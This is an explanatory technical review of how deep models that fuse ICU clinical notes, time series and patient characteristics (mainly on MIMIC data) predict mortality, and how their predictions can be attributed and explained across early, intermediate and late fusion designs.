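# Explaining deep models that combine clinical notes, time series and patient characteristics

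## The data in a hospital record and what an explanation of a prediction is

Researchers train deep neural networks on electronic hospital records to predict events such as death in hospital or sudden deterioration. Many of these networks combine the free text that nurses and doctors write, repeated measurements such as heart rate, and fixed facts such as age. The output is usually one probability, computed from thousands of input numbers through arithmetic that nobody can follow by eye. An explanation of a prediction is an account of which inputs produced the probability and how much each one raised or lowered it.

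Researchers call each kind of data a modality. In *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications*, Pan, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the word only for data that come from different measurement processes, so two types of brain scan count as two views of one modality. Of the studies they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, 19 paired structured records with free text. Their structured records include both fixed facts and repeated measurements. An explanation has to distinguish between them because a clinician can act on a falling blood pressure but not on a patient's age.

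### Four forms of data

Much of the research uses records from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, released de-identified data on 53,423 intensive care stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012. Of the adult hospital admissions, 11.5% ended in death. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive care stays at the same hospital, according to *M3*, a paper on querying clinical databases through language models. A method that works on both databases has therefore been tested on only one hospital's charting habits.

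Static data are the smallest part of the record, but they are easy to misread. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted the birth dates of patients over 89, who therefore appear in MIMIC-III with ages above 300. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* that diagnosis codes carry no timestamps, so a code may describe a condition that doctors found only after the moment of prediction. Some static facts also reach the model as text. *Integrating Physiological Time Series and Clinical Notes with Deep Learning* (2020) uses what the hospital knew at admission, such as the chief complaint and past medical history, alongside notes that staff wrote later.

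Charted events are laboratory results and the measurements that nurses verify and enter about once an hour. Johnson and colleagues count an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission. These data arrive irregularly because staff chart heart rate on a schedule but test glucose when a doctor orders it.

Bedside monitors produce far denser signals. Li, Gu and colleagues (2023) note in *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* that one vital sign sampled every second gives about 86,000 values a day. They reduced the signals to one value every three minutes, or 480 per channel per day. The monitors have no direct link to the hospital's record system, and only 34% of the waveform records can be matched to a patient's other data. After matching all their modalities, Li and colleagues had 4,729 records left. Losing so many records is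 a practical reason to use only charted events and notes.

Notes are long and infrequent. MIMIC-III contains over 2 million of them, according to *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction* (2016). *Clinical Utility of the Automatic Phenotype Annotation in Unstructured Clinical Notes* (2021) reports an interval of roughly 12 hours between notes. In *ISeeU2*, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020) measured the nursing notes of 16,970 patients and found a median of 952 words per patient, with half of the patients between 724 and 1,310 and one at 33,771. Their model accepted up to 500 words and dropped the beginning of longer text. An explanation of such a model cannot attribute any of the prediction to the dropped words, even if they contained important information about the patient.

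### The 48-hour mortality task

One standard task uses most of these data. Harutyunyan and colleagues defined it on MIMIC-III as predicting, from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay, whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. They excluded patients under 18, stays shorter than 48 hours, and admissions with several intensive care stays or transfers between units. That left 21,139 stays, of which 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still uses this task, on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV with the same 17 clinical variables.

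Before a network can process the measurements, someone has to put them on a regular grid. *Improving Medical Predictions by Irregular Multimodal Electronic Health Records Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a variable with the values 10, 8 and 12 at 1.2, 1.5 and 3.7 hours after admission. An hourly grid keeps only the last value in each hour, which gives the sequence missing, 8, missing, 12. The third hour is then filled with the previous value, 8. The first hour has no previous value, so Zhang and colleagues use the average over all patients, while Harutyunyan and colleagues insert a preset "normal" value (86 for heart rate, for instance). The network also receives an observation mask, here 0, 1, 0, 1, that marks which values are real measurements. The pattern of gaps can also carry information about the patient.

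The 17 variables then grow to 76 numbers an hour. Horvath, Berchier and colleagues (2023), in *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III*, set out the count:

| Kind of input | Numbers per hour |
|---|---|
| 12 continuous variables (such as heart rate, temperature, pH) | 12 |
| Capillary refill rate, as categories | 2 |
| Four Glasgow Coma Scale scores, as categories | 45 |
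| Observation masks, one for each of the 17 variables | 17 |
| Total | 76 |

The Glasgow Coma Scale grades consciousness by eye opening, speech and movement, and the fourth score is their total. Each category of these scores becomes a separate 0/1 input, so more than half of the 76 numbers describe the patient's level of consciousness. Over 48 hours the grid holds 48 × 76 = 3,648 numbers. The 17 variables include height and weight but not age or sex, so a researcher who wants those in the model has to add them.

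Notes are also an addition to the original task. *Using Clinical Notes with Time Series Data for ICU Management* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to discard notes without a recorded time and then patients without notes. This left 11,579 patients in that paper. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, followed the same procedure and kept 15,861 stays, with a death rate of about 11%. Studies that report using the same benchmark can therefore include different patients. They also differ in how much text they use. Yang and colleagues take the latest five notes, at up to 1,024 tokens each, while Bakumenko and colleagues use a single joined document of up to 8,192 tokens.

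An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, serves as an example. Her total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 15 (fully alert) down to 3, is 14 on admission, 10 after a day and 6 near the end of the second day. At hour 40 a nurse writes a note that includes the word "unresponsive". At hour 48 a model that combines her age, measurements and notes estimates her risk of dying in hospital at 0.62.

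### From record to risk score

An encoder turns each modality into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Fusion combines the modalities by joining the data, the vectors or separate predictions.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the hours in order and carries a memory vector *c* from each hour to the next. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the update, which simplifies to *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *g*ₜ, where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The network computes the new content *g*ₜ from the data for hour *t* and its own previous output. The weights *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The patient's first consciousness score can influence the result only through 47 further updates, so nobody can determine its effect by inspecting the network's weights.

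In a transformer, each element of the input, whether an hour or a token, takes in a weighted mixture of information directly from all the others instead of through such a chain. The network computes these weights, called attention, separately for each patient.

Clinical BERT is a transformer pretrained on clinical text. In *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data*, Husmann, Yèche and colleagues (2022) used it to turn each note into 768 numbers and added the time of the note as a 769th. None of these numbers corresponds to a single word such as "unresponsive", so an explanation in terms of words has to trace the numbers' contributions to the prediction back through Clinical BERT.

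AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUPRC is the proportion of the highest-ranked patients who died, averaged over successive cut-offs. Random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate, which is about 0.13 in the standard task.

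Suppose 2 of 10 patients die and the model ranks them 1st and 3rd by risk. Of the 16 possible pairs of a death and a survivor, 15 are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.94. Among the patients ranked at or above each death, the share who die is 1 in 1 for the first death and 2 in 3 for the second. The average of these shares, 0.83, is the AUPRC. Now suppose 2 of 100 patients die and the model ranks them 5th and 10th. AUROC is again 0.94 (184 of 196 pairs), but AUPRC falls to 0.20 because eight of the ten highest-ranked patients survive, and a ward that responds to alarms would see more false ones.

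Husmann and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.862 and an AUPRC of 0.515 for the original benchmark's LSTM, which uses only measurements. Bakumenko and colleagues report 0.855 and 0.485 for their own LSTM on measurements, and 0.876 and 0.526 for a transformer on notes. AUPRC depends on the death rate, so AUPRCs from a cohort with 13% deaths and one with 11% are not strictly comparable.

Neither score measures calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed death rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 62 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 0.62 die. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their LSTMs were reasonably calibrated on the mortality task, while logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk.

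Explanations often use the logit, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), instead of the probability *p*. A risk of 0.5 has a logit of 0, the average risk of 0.13 has one of −1.9, and the invented patient's risk of 0.62 has one of 0.5. The gap of 2.4 between her and the average patient can be split into parts that add up, say 1.2 from the notes, 0.9 from the measurements and 0.3 from her age. Probabilities do not add in this way. The same 1.2 from the notes raises her risk by 20 percentage points if it is added first (from 0.13 to 0.33) and by 29 points if it is added last (from 0.33 to 0.62).

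### What counts as an explanation

A split of this kind consists of attributions, numbers that measure how much each input raised or lowered the prediction for this one patient. Explaining a model's general behaviour requires different methods. Husmann and colleagues, for example, added types of note to their model one after another and measured the AUPRC over the whole test set. Such an experiment can show that nursing notes help on average, but not that a nursing note drove the 0.62. Averages can also hide what matters in a single case, since a word that is decisive for three patients in a thousand barely changes the mean.

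Many methods explain a model after it has been trained. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez call their coloured words post hoc because the colours show how words affect the predicted risk without describing the network's internal mechanism or reducing its accuracy. The alternative is a model designed to be readable. The usual example is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But the logistic regression in the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues has 714 inputs, from six statistics over seven stretches of time for each of 17 variables, and few clinicians would call 714 weights readable. It gave up less accuracy than one might expect, since the LSTMs scored higher on mortality but the difference was not statistically significant for three of the six variants. Some designs combine the two approaches. Bakumenko and colleagues join two deep models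 with a small logistic regression, so people can inspect the last step directly but need post hoc methods for the earlier ones.

Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) observe in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In their own paper, "interpretability" means relating a prediction to its input features, while "explainability" is a broader term that includes the model's inner workings and its effects on people.

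The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters more for judging an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible if it agrees with what a clinician considers relevant. A display might highlight "unresponsive" in the invented patient's note, which any intensive care nurse would find sensible. But if the model based its prediction of 0.62 on something else, such as how often staff measured her, the display is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation might point to an observation mask and make no sense to a clinician, which would be a good reason to distrust the model. Approval from clinicians is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Researchers often check faithfulness with the deletion test, in which they remove inputs in order of attribution and measure how the model's performance changes.

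Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes the model rather than the disease. If age contributes 0.3 to the logit, the model has learned from the records of past patients to associate her age with death. The attribution does not show what would have happened to her at 50.

### Questions about one risk score

A clinician at the invented patient's bedside has to decide what to do with the 0.62, and would want to know:

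- Which facts raised the score, and did anything lower it?
- Do the notes and the measurements point the same way? If they conflict, which should I recheck?
- "Unresponsive" and a coma score of 6 may be one observation written down twice. Did the model count it twice?
- How old is the latest consciousness score, and is it a real measurement or a filled-in value?
- Is she sedated, and could the model have known?
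- Of 100 patients with this score, how many die?

An auditor has more time and worries instead that the score may be right for the wrong reasons. Several of the questions below are adapted from a checklist that Mesinovic and colleagues propose for clinical models.

- Did every input exist at hour 48, including the note and any diagnosis codes?
- If someone deletes "unresponsive" from the note, does the risk fall by about as much as the explanation implies?
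- What did the explanation use as its reference for "no information", and does the ranking of inputs survive another choice?
- Has anyone measured the quality of the explanations, and has a clinician reviewed them?
- Would a simpler, readable model have predicted her risk as well?
- Do the score and its explanation hold up for patients of another age or sex, or in another hospital?

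## Ways of combining notes, time series and patient characteristics

How easily anyone can answer such questions depends on the stage at which a model combines its modalities. Early fusion combines the input data, intermediate fusion combines the vectors that the encoders produce, and late fusion combines the predictions made from each modality. The numbers that a clinician or auditor can inspect therefore differ between the three designs.

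### Early fusion

Early fusion starts by putting all of the invented patient's data into one long list of numbers. Her 48-hour grid supplies 3,648 numbers, and her age and sex add two. The simplest way to turn the note into numbers is to count how often each word appears. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the note adds 5,000 counts, nearly all of them zero, and the count for "unresponsive" is 1. A single model then computes her risk from all 8,650 numbers.

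Every position in this list has a name, so an attribution method can assign a value directly to "heart rate at hour 12" or to "unresponsive". The model can also learn an interaction between any two inputs, for example that a low coma score matters less when the note mentions a sedative.

Word counts discard word order and context. *Multi-Modal Fusion of Routine Care Electronic Health Records (EHR)* (Ben-Miled, Shebesh and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion models, compares a record in which a patient "denies" confusion with one in which she "has developed confusion". The count for "confusion" is 1 in both. Researchers also average measurements to shorten the list, which discards how the measurements changed over time. The invented patient's coma scores of 14, 10 and 6 average 10, and so do the same scores in reverse order, from a patient who is improving. An explanation of a model that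 receives only the average can attribute a prediction to the coma score but not to its fall.

Early fusion loses much of its advantage for explanation if it represents the notes with Clinical BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings instead of word counts. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) keeps the words by writing the structured data out as text and putting it in one prompt with the notes.

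### Intermediate fusion by concatenation

In intermediate fusion an LSTM might turn the invented patient's 48 hours into a vector *m*, Clinical BERT her note into a vector *n*, and a small network her age and sex into a vector *s*. Concatenation places them end to end, *h* = [*m*; *n*; *s*]. Jandoubi and Akhloufi (2026), in *MultiCardioNet*, compute the risk from such a vector as

*p* = σ(*W*₂ δ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂).

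The matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ are fixed after training, and σ converts a logit into a probability. The function δ is nonlinear, and a common choice for it replaces negative numbers with zero.

The modalities interact at δ. Before δ, *W*₁*h* is a sum of three terms, one for each modality, because every column of *W*₁ multiplies an entry of *m*, *n* or *s*. Without δ, the logit would also be a sum of three such terms, so anyone could read off each modality's contribution, but the model could not represent interactions between modalities.

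Suppose one entry of *W*₁*h* + *b*₁ receives 0.8 from the measurements, 0.6 from the notes and −1.0 from the constant. The total is 0.4, which δ leaves unchanged. Without the notes the total is −0.2, and without the measurements it is −0.4. δ turns both into 0, so removing either modality removes the full 0.4. Crediting each modality with the amount lost when it is removed would give a total of 0.8, twice the actual amount. Dividing the 0.4 requires a rule that the model itself does not provide.

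Jandoubi and Akhloufi's model uses data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient will die or start on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in the following 48 hours. It encodes radiology reports with CXR-BERT, a language model for chest X-ray reports, whose output is as hard to interpret as Clinical BERT's. To find out which words mattered, Jandoubi and Akhloufi trained a simpler model to predict the original model's risk scores from the words in the reports. The simpler model explained only 23% of the variance in those scores, so its list of important words is weak evidence of which words the original model relies on.

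They also trained a version of the full model on weighted word counts instead of CXR-BERT vectors. Its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.901 for the original. Someone who has to explain predictions may well prefer the word counts despite the slightly lower AUROC, because each text input corresponds to a specific word.

### Gates and cross-attention

A gated model computes for each patient how to mix the vectors. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, gives the simplest form, for measurements and notes with vectors of equal length:

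*g* = σ(*W*[*m*; *n*] + *b*)

*z* = *g* ⊙ *m* + (1 − *g*) ⊙ *n*

Every entry of *g* lies between 0 and 1, but these values are not the share of the prediction that comes from the measurements. If an entry of *g* is 0.7 and the matching entries of *m* and *n* are 1 and 2, the measurements contribute 0.7 to that entry of *z* and the notes contribute 0.6, which is nearly an even split. The layers after the gate can then amplify some entries of *z* and discard others. The gate also depends on both vectors, so the notes influence the weight given to the measurements.

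Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeliMF*, combine a gate with cross-attention to predict delirium, an acute state of confusion, from the first 24 hours in intensive care. In cross-attention each measurement's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the note's tokens, with weights that depend on how well the two match. In the invented patient's case, the vector for her last coma score might take in mostly "unresponsive". The model then averages these text-informed vectors into a vector *c* and computes

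*z* = *ag* ⊙ *c* + (1 − *ag*) ⊙ *m*,

where *a* is 1 for a patient with a radiology report and 0 for a patient without one. Among patients with reports the gate averaged 0.45. That does not mean that 45% of the information came from text, because *c* already contains the measurements.

The factor *a* is more useful for explanation than the gate, because when *a* is 0, *z* equals *m* exactly and the text has no influence. Sadanandan's formula has no such factor. It represents a missing note by a vector of zeros, so the network has to learn a gate close to 1 to pass the measurements on undiminished. In DeliMF, an auditor can set *a* to 0 for a patient who has a report and see how much the predicted risk changes. This comparison is imperfect because the model learned to handle *a* = 0 from patients without reports, who developed delirium less often.

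Yang, Huang and colleagues compared DeliMF with a separately trained model that did not use text. For a 61-year-old whose report described bleeding around the brain, the model without text predicted 0.21 and DeliMF predicted 0.56. The difference of 0.35 cannot be attributed entirely to the report, because the two models may also treat the measurements differently.

### Late fusion

Late fusion trains a complete model for each modality and then combines their predictions. For the invented patient, suppose the notes model predicts a risk of 0.74, the measurements model 0.57 and the static model 0.22. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.37 + 0.228 + 0.022 = 0.62. A clinician can see all three predictions and their weights, and can tell that the notes indicate a higher risk than the measurements. Bakumenko and colleagues, who combine two models with logistic regression,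 point out that a hospital can also monitor each model separately and use one alone when the other's data are missing.

However, a weighted average cannot represent interactions between modalities. Suppose the nurse had added that the patient was on propofol, a sedative, and the notes model had therefore predicted 0.54. The combined risk would fall by 0.10. It would fall by the same amount if her coma score had been 14 throughout, although sedation is mainly a reason to discount a low score. A more flexible final step could let one prediction alter the effect of another, but it would still receive only one number per modality, so it could not connect "propofol" with the coma score.

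The separate predictions are also easy to misread. The 0.74 is her risk as predicted from the notes alone, and part of it probably reflects the same unconsciousness that raised the prediction from the measurements to 0.57. Late fusion lets readers compare the modalities' predictions, but it doesn't show how much one modality adds to the others.

### Aligning notes with measurements

The invented patient has a coma score in most hourly slots but only a few notes, say at hours 5, 27 and 40. The simplest way to combine them is to average the note vectors over the stay and join the result to the summary of the measurements. Each note then has a weight of one third, and the average is the same whether "unresponsive" came in the first note or the last. In *Development and external validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence mortality prediction model*, Mamandipoor, Hsu and colleagues (2025)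 keep the order by encoding each note separately and passing the vectors through an LSTM. Jandoubi and Akhloufi join the texts before encoding them, but their encoder accepts at most 512 tokens, so part of a long series of reports is lost.

A model can instead join the latest note to each hour's measurements. If *x*ₜ holds the measurements for hour *t* and *n*ₜ is the vector of the latest note available by then, the input for that hour is [*x*ₜ; *n*ₜ]. The note from hour 27 appears in 13 consecutive inputs until the next one replaces it. An attribution method therefore produces 13 values for the note, which must be added up before comparing it with a single blood pressure reading. By hour 39 the note is 12 hours old, and the model cannot account for its age unless the input also includes the note's time. Sadanandan likewise reuses the latest radiology report for each hourly prediction.

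Time-stamped designs dispense with the grid. *Integrating Physiological Time Series and Clinical Notes with Deep Learning* already described each variable in 2020 as a list of times and a list of values. DeliMF turns every measurement into a vector

*x* = *v* *w* + *E* + TE(*t*),

where *v* is the measured value, *w* and *E* are vectors that the model has learned for that variable, and TE(*t*) encodes the exact time. A coma score of 6 at hour 46.3 becomes one such vector. The average patient in that study had 217 measurements in 24 hours, while the standard benchmark's grid would hold 24 × 76 = 1,824 numbers for the same period. An explanation can then refer to real measurements only, with no filled-in values among them.

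Cross-attention can connect these measurements to notes from any time, including later ones. In *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), a model for kidney transplant patients, each time point can use only notes written at or before it. DeliMF has no such restriction within its 24 hours, so the processed vector for hour 2 may contain information from a note written at hour 20. This does not leak future information into the prediction, which is made at hour 24, but it makes the vector misleading as a description of the patient at hour 2.

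Notes and time series can only be aligned as accurately as their timestamps allow. Sadanandan points out that the MIMIC databases record when staff filed a note, not when they made the observation. The invented patient's note from hour 40 might describe her condition at hour 37, so an explanation cannot establish from these times whether the nurse noticed the change before it appeared in the coma score.

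### Where static data enter

One option is to copy static data to every hour, so that the invented patient's age appears 48 times. The LSTM can then use her age when it processes each heart rate. As with repeated notes, the effect of age is spread over 48 attributions, so a chart that shows only the largest individual attributions will understate it.

Mamandipoor and colleagues add static data at the end. A small network condenses age, sex, earlier illnesses and similar facts into 16 numbers, which are combined with the vectors from the other encoders. Age now has a single attribution, but it can modify only the summary of the 48 hours, not how the model processes any one hour. *DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) uses cross-attention between static data and the hourly sequence, which lets static data affect individual hours without being copied into each one.

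Static data predict poorly alone but improve predictions somewhat when combined with measurements. On MIMIC-III, Mamandipoor and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.18 for static data, 0.47 for time-varying data and 0.53 for both. In Guo's DT-ICU, replacing the demographic data with zeros reduced AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.80. These data also include insurance type, type of intensive care unit and urgency of admission, so the reduction may have little to do with age or sex.

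### Which designs researchers use and how well they predict

Pan and colleagues found intermediate fusion in 49 of the 53 studies they reviewed, early fusion in one and late fusion in one. Forty-one studies concatenated vectors and eight used attention. Most published models therefore use the type of fusion that makes each modality's contribution hardest to determine.

Labels for fusion methods are unreliable in this literature. Ben-Miled and colleagues list 31 models and classify 17 as "representation learning fusion", 11 as "encoding fusion" and 2 as "decision fusion", while one can take any form. Their "decision fusion" joins the vectors of separate encoders before a final classifier, which is more commonly called intermediate fusion. Their "encoding fusion" is close to early fusion, but only 2 of those 11 models include clinical notes. What can be inspected in a model depends on where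 it combines the data, whatever the fusion method is called.

In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested all three designs on patients of the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. They used six months of records to predict whether doctors would diagnose metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, one month later. The records included demographics and diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and the 20 latest notes. They held back a fifth of each cohort for testing and compared F1 scores, which balance the share of alarms that are correct against the share of cases found, averaged over the two outcomes.

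| Cancer | Patients | Text alone | Early fusion, without text | Late fusion | Intermediate fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 743 | 0.799 | 0.678 | 0.822 | 0.845 |
| Colon | 387 | 0.723 | 0.566 | 0.597 | 0.786 |
| Lung | 870 | 0.832 | 0.582 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Prostate | 1,890 | 0.807 | 0.679 | 0.828 | 0.845 |

Intermediate fusion had the best F1 in three cohorts, and the text-only model had the best F1 in lung cancer. (The abstract gives 0.829 as the text-only model's F1 in lung cancer, but the results table lists that figure as its AUROC.) The ranking depends partly on the measure, since late fusion had a higher AUPRC than intermediate fusion in prostate cancer (0.643 against 0.605).

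The early-fusion column is not directly comparable with the others, because Rugolon and colleagues left the notes out of that model. Text did not fit into its table of numbers, yet it was the best single modality in every cohort. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about early fusion as such. A fairer comparison is with the model that used only laboratory results, which an encoder processed month by month. Early fusion had those results as well as the medications and static data, but averaged over the six months, and it still scored lower than the laboratory model in breast, lung and prostate cancer. Averaging apparently reduced performance more than the additional data improved it.

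Late fusion performed poorly for colon cancer, probably because of how it weighted the models. Rugolon and colleagues weighted each model in proportion to its AUPRC on validation data. If those scores resembled the test scores, the text model received only about 36% of the weight, and the rest went to three models that ranked patients barely better than chance.

The colon result also comes from fewer than 80 test patients. When Rugolon and colleagues repeated the experiment over five different splits, intermediate fusion's F1 in colon cancer dropped from 0.786 to 0.633. Intermediate fusion now came first in all four cohorts, including lung cancer (0.822 against 0.797 for text). But in breast, lung and prostate cancer, its AUPRC did not differ significantly from that of late fusion or text alone. In those cohorts, a hospital could choose the design that is easier to explain without a demonstrable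 loss of accuracy. Rugolon and colleagues computed Shapley values only for the intermediate models.

Yang, Huang and colleagues compared three fusion designs on the same data, with 4,688 test patients. The gated model had an AUROC of 0.803 and an AUPRC of 0.360, compared with 0.784 and 0.348 for concatenation and 0.782 and 0.331 for late fusion. A model without text had 0.800 and 0.334, so adding text lowered the AUROC of the two simpler designs. The gated model may have done better because it has an explicit switch for missing text, as only 55% of the patients had a report.

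All three designs in Jandoubi and Akhloufi's study included text, and their AUROCs differed only slightly, at 0.901 for intermediate fusion, 0.891 for early fusion and 0.879 for late fusion. The intermediate model used enriched summaries of the structured data, such as minimum values and trends, and the paper does not state that the other two received them. Some of the intermediate model's advantage may therefore come from better inputs.

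The best design also depends on the data. *Actionwave* (2026) compares nine methods of fusing bedside waveforms with hospital records. Concatenation performed best on VitalDB, a database of surgical patients, and late fusion performed best on MC-MED, which covers an emergency department. On MIMIC-III, a model that used only the records outperformed all nine (an average AUROC of 0.632, against 0.622 for the best fusion). A faithful explanation of such a fused model could still show that it relies heavily on the waveforms, even though leaving them out would improve predictions.

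## Deciding what counts as one input and what its absence means

An attribution compares a patient's record with the same record minus one part. Whatever the fusion design, a researcher first has to decide how large that part is and what the model receives in its place. Both decisions can change the size and even the sign of an attribution for the same model and patient.

### From tokens and hours to readable units

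The smallest possible units are the tokens and numbers that enter the network, but few of them mean much alone. A language model may split "unresponsive" into several tokens, each with its own attribution. Li and colleagues left out word fragments when they ranked the tokens that raised the predicted risk of death. The top token was "arrest", which they connected with cardiac arrest, but it could also come from "respiratory arrest" or "no arrest".

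Bakumenko and colleagues join the fragments into words and attach negations to the word that follows, so "denies pain" becomes one unit. If a word occurs several times, they show only its highest attribution. For example, if "unresponsive" appears three times in the invented patient's notes, with attributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the display would show 0.3, although the word contributed 0.7 in total. This is acceptable in a list of striking words, but adding up the numbers in such a list would give a misleading total.

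Bakumenko and colleagues add up the 0/1 inputs that belong to each measured variable and merge consecutive hours with the same sign into a window. "Low coma score, hours 25 to 48" is then one entry instead of 24, which is closer to how a clinician would describe the patient. A static fact such as age is already a single unit, but insurance type usually enters the model as several 0/1 inputs.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) use even larger units. They trained a second network to describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of 1,280 recurring patterns, each involving a few variables over certain stretches of time. Patterns linked to high mortality included respiratory failure and shock that required vasopressors. A language model wrote labels for the patterns, and four clinicians gave a sample of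 30 labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Removing the time windows and the grouping of variables by organ system made the patterns much harder to read but had little effect on faithfulness.

### Comparing units of different size

Ranking a word, a 24-hour episode and the patient's age together is meaningless without a rule for adding up the importance scores of their parts, because the episode contains far more inputs than the word. The same problem arises in comparing how much the notes and the measurements contributed to the predicted risk of 0.62.

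Suppose a researcher measures each modality's contribution by adding up its absolute attributions. The 48-hour grid has 3,648 inputs, and a short note has 512 tokens. If every attribution is noise of size 0.001, the measurements total 3.648 and the note 0.512, so the measurements appear to account for 88% of the prediction. If the notes run to 8,192 tokens, they appear to account for 69%, because these shares depend only on the number of inputs in each modality and not on the patient.

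| Source of noise | Inputs | Sum of absolute values | Typical size of signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour grid | 3,648 | 3.648 | 0.060 |
| Short note | 512 | 0.512 | 0.023 |
| Long notes | 8,192 | 8.192 | 0.091 |

Signed sums reduce the problem because positive and negative errors largely cancel, although errors that all have the same sign do not. If the errors are independent and equally often positive and negative, the size of their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For the grid, this gives 0.001 × √3,648 ≈ 0.06, which is small next to the 0.9 that the measurements contributed to the invented patient's logit.

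Signed sums can also be compared across modalities if all the attributions divide up the same output. Li and colleagues object to explaining each modality independently because the resulting contributions are "incompatible". Their method distributes one prediction over the inputs of all modalities.

The drawback is that real effects can also cancel. The measurements' 0.9 might be the sum of 1.5 from a low coma score and −0.6 from a steady blood pressure. Showing the positive and negative totals next to the net figure makes this visible.

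If someone needs absolute values, comparing them with random attributions helps. Suppose the grid totals 4.2 and the short note 1.1, so that the grid appears to have 79% of the influence. Noise alone would produce 3.648 for the grid and 0.512 for the note. Subtracting these leaves 0.55 for the grid and 0.59 for the note, so the note's total is now slightly larger. A researcher can estimate the noise by retraining the model on shuffled outcomes, so that no input has a real relationship with death, and computing the attributions again. The subtraction is approximate because noise enlarges some real effects and shrinks others. It also requires the two models' predictions to vary by similar amounts.

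For models that combine images with text, *MM-SHAP* (2022) cuts the image into roughly as many patches as the text has tokens, then adds up absolute Shapley values. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) applies the same rule to models that generate text. A researcher could similarly cut the 48-hour record into 136 units, each covering one variable over six hours. But four-hour blocks would give 204 units and possibly a different result.

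*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares modalities by their average attribution instead of their total. Averages do not grow with length, but they dilute the contribution of important inputs. Adding 500 words that the model ignores to a 500-word note roughly halves the note's average.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) keeps the ranking within each modality and takes the balance between modalities from a separate experiment, which masks all the text, all of the image, or both. Suppose such an experiment assigns 1.2 to the invented patient's notes and 0.9 to her measurements, while their absolute attributions total 1.1 and 4.2. Multiplying every measurement's attribution by 0.2 brings the two totals to roughly the same ratio as 1.2 to 0.9. A blood pressure reading with an attribution of 0.05 falls to 0.01 and now ranks below a word with 0.02. This rule is easier to defend than equal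 lengths or averages because the balance comes from how the model's output changes when the data are masked.

Unequal numbers do not always distort the result. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces outputs to training examples rather than inputs, but its data have the same imbalance. Image tokens made up about 78% of a sequence in a chest X-ray dataset and 93% in another dataset. Giving images and text equal weight had little effect because both activated many of the same internal features. It is therefore worth calculating the totals with and without a correction before relying on either.

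### What the baseline input stands for

The choice of baseline input determines which question an attribution answers.

| Baseline | What it stands for | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in standardised data | An average patient | Why does her risk differ from an average patient's? |
| "Normal" values | A patient with healthy measurements | How much do her abnormal values matter? |
| Padding tokens | An empty document | What does the text add? |
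| Resampled values | Other patients from the data | Why does her risk differ from the average prediction? |

Zero is the easiest of these to misread. Researchers usually standardise each numeric variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the mean heart rate is 85 and the standard deviation is 17, a heart rate of 119 becomes 2 and a heart rate of 85 becomes 0. A zero therefore means an average heart rate, not a missing one. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a heart rate of 85 gets no attribution, however much the model relies on heart rate.

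Bakumenko and colleagues describe their all-zero baseline as the absence of measurements. Their network skips hours in which every number is zero, so the description fits the baseline itself. But integrated gradients also evaluates the network at points between the baseline and the real record, where it processes the hours as usual. At those points, a heart rate of 119 moves towards the average of 85 instead of disappearing. In contrast, setting the 0/1 inputs to zero leaves an hour with no category of consciousness, which never happens in real records because the preprocessing fills every gap.

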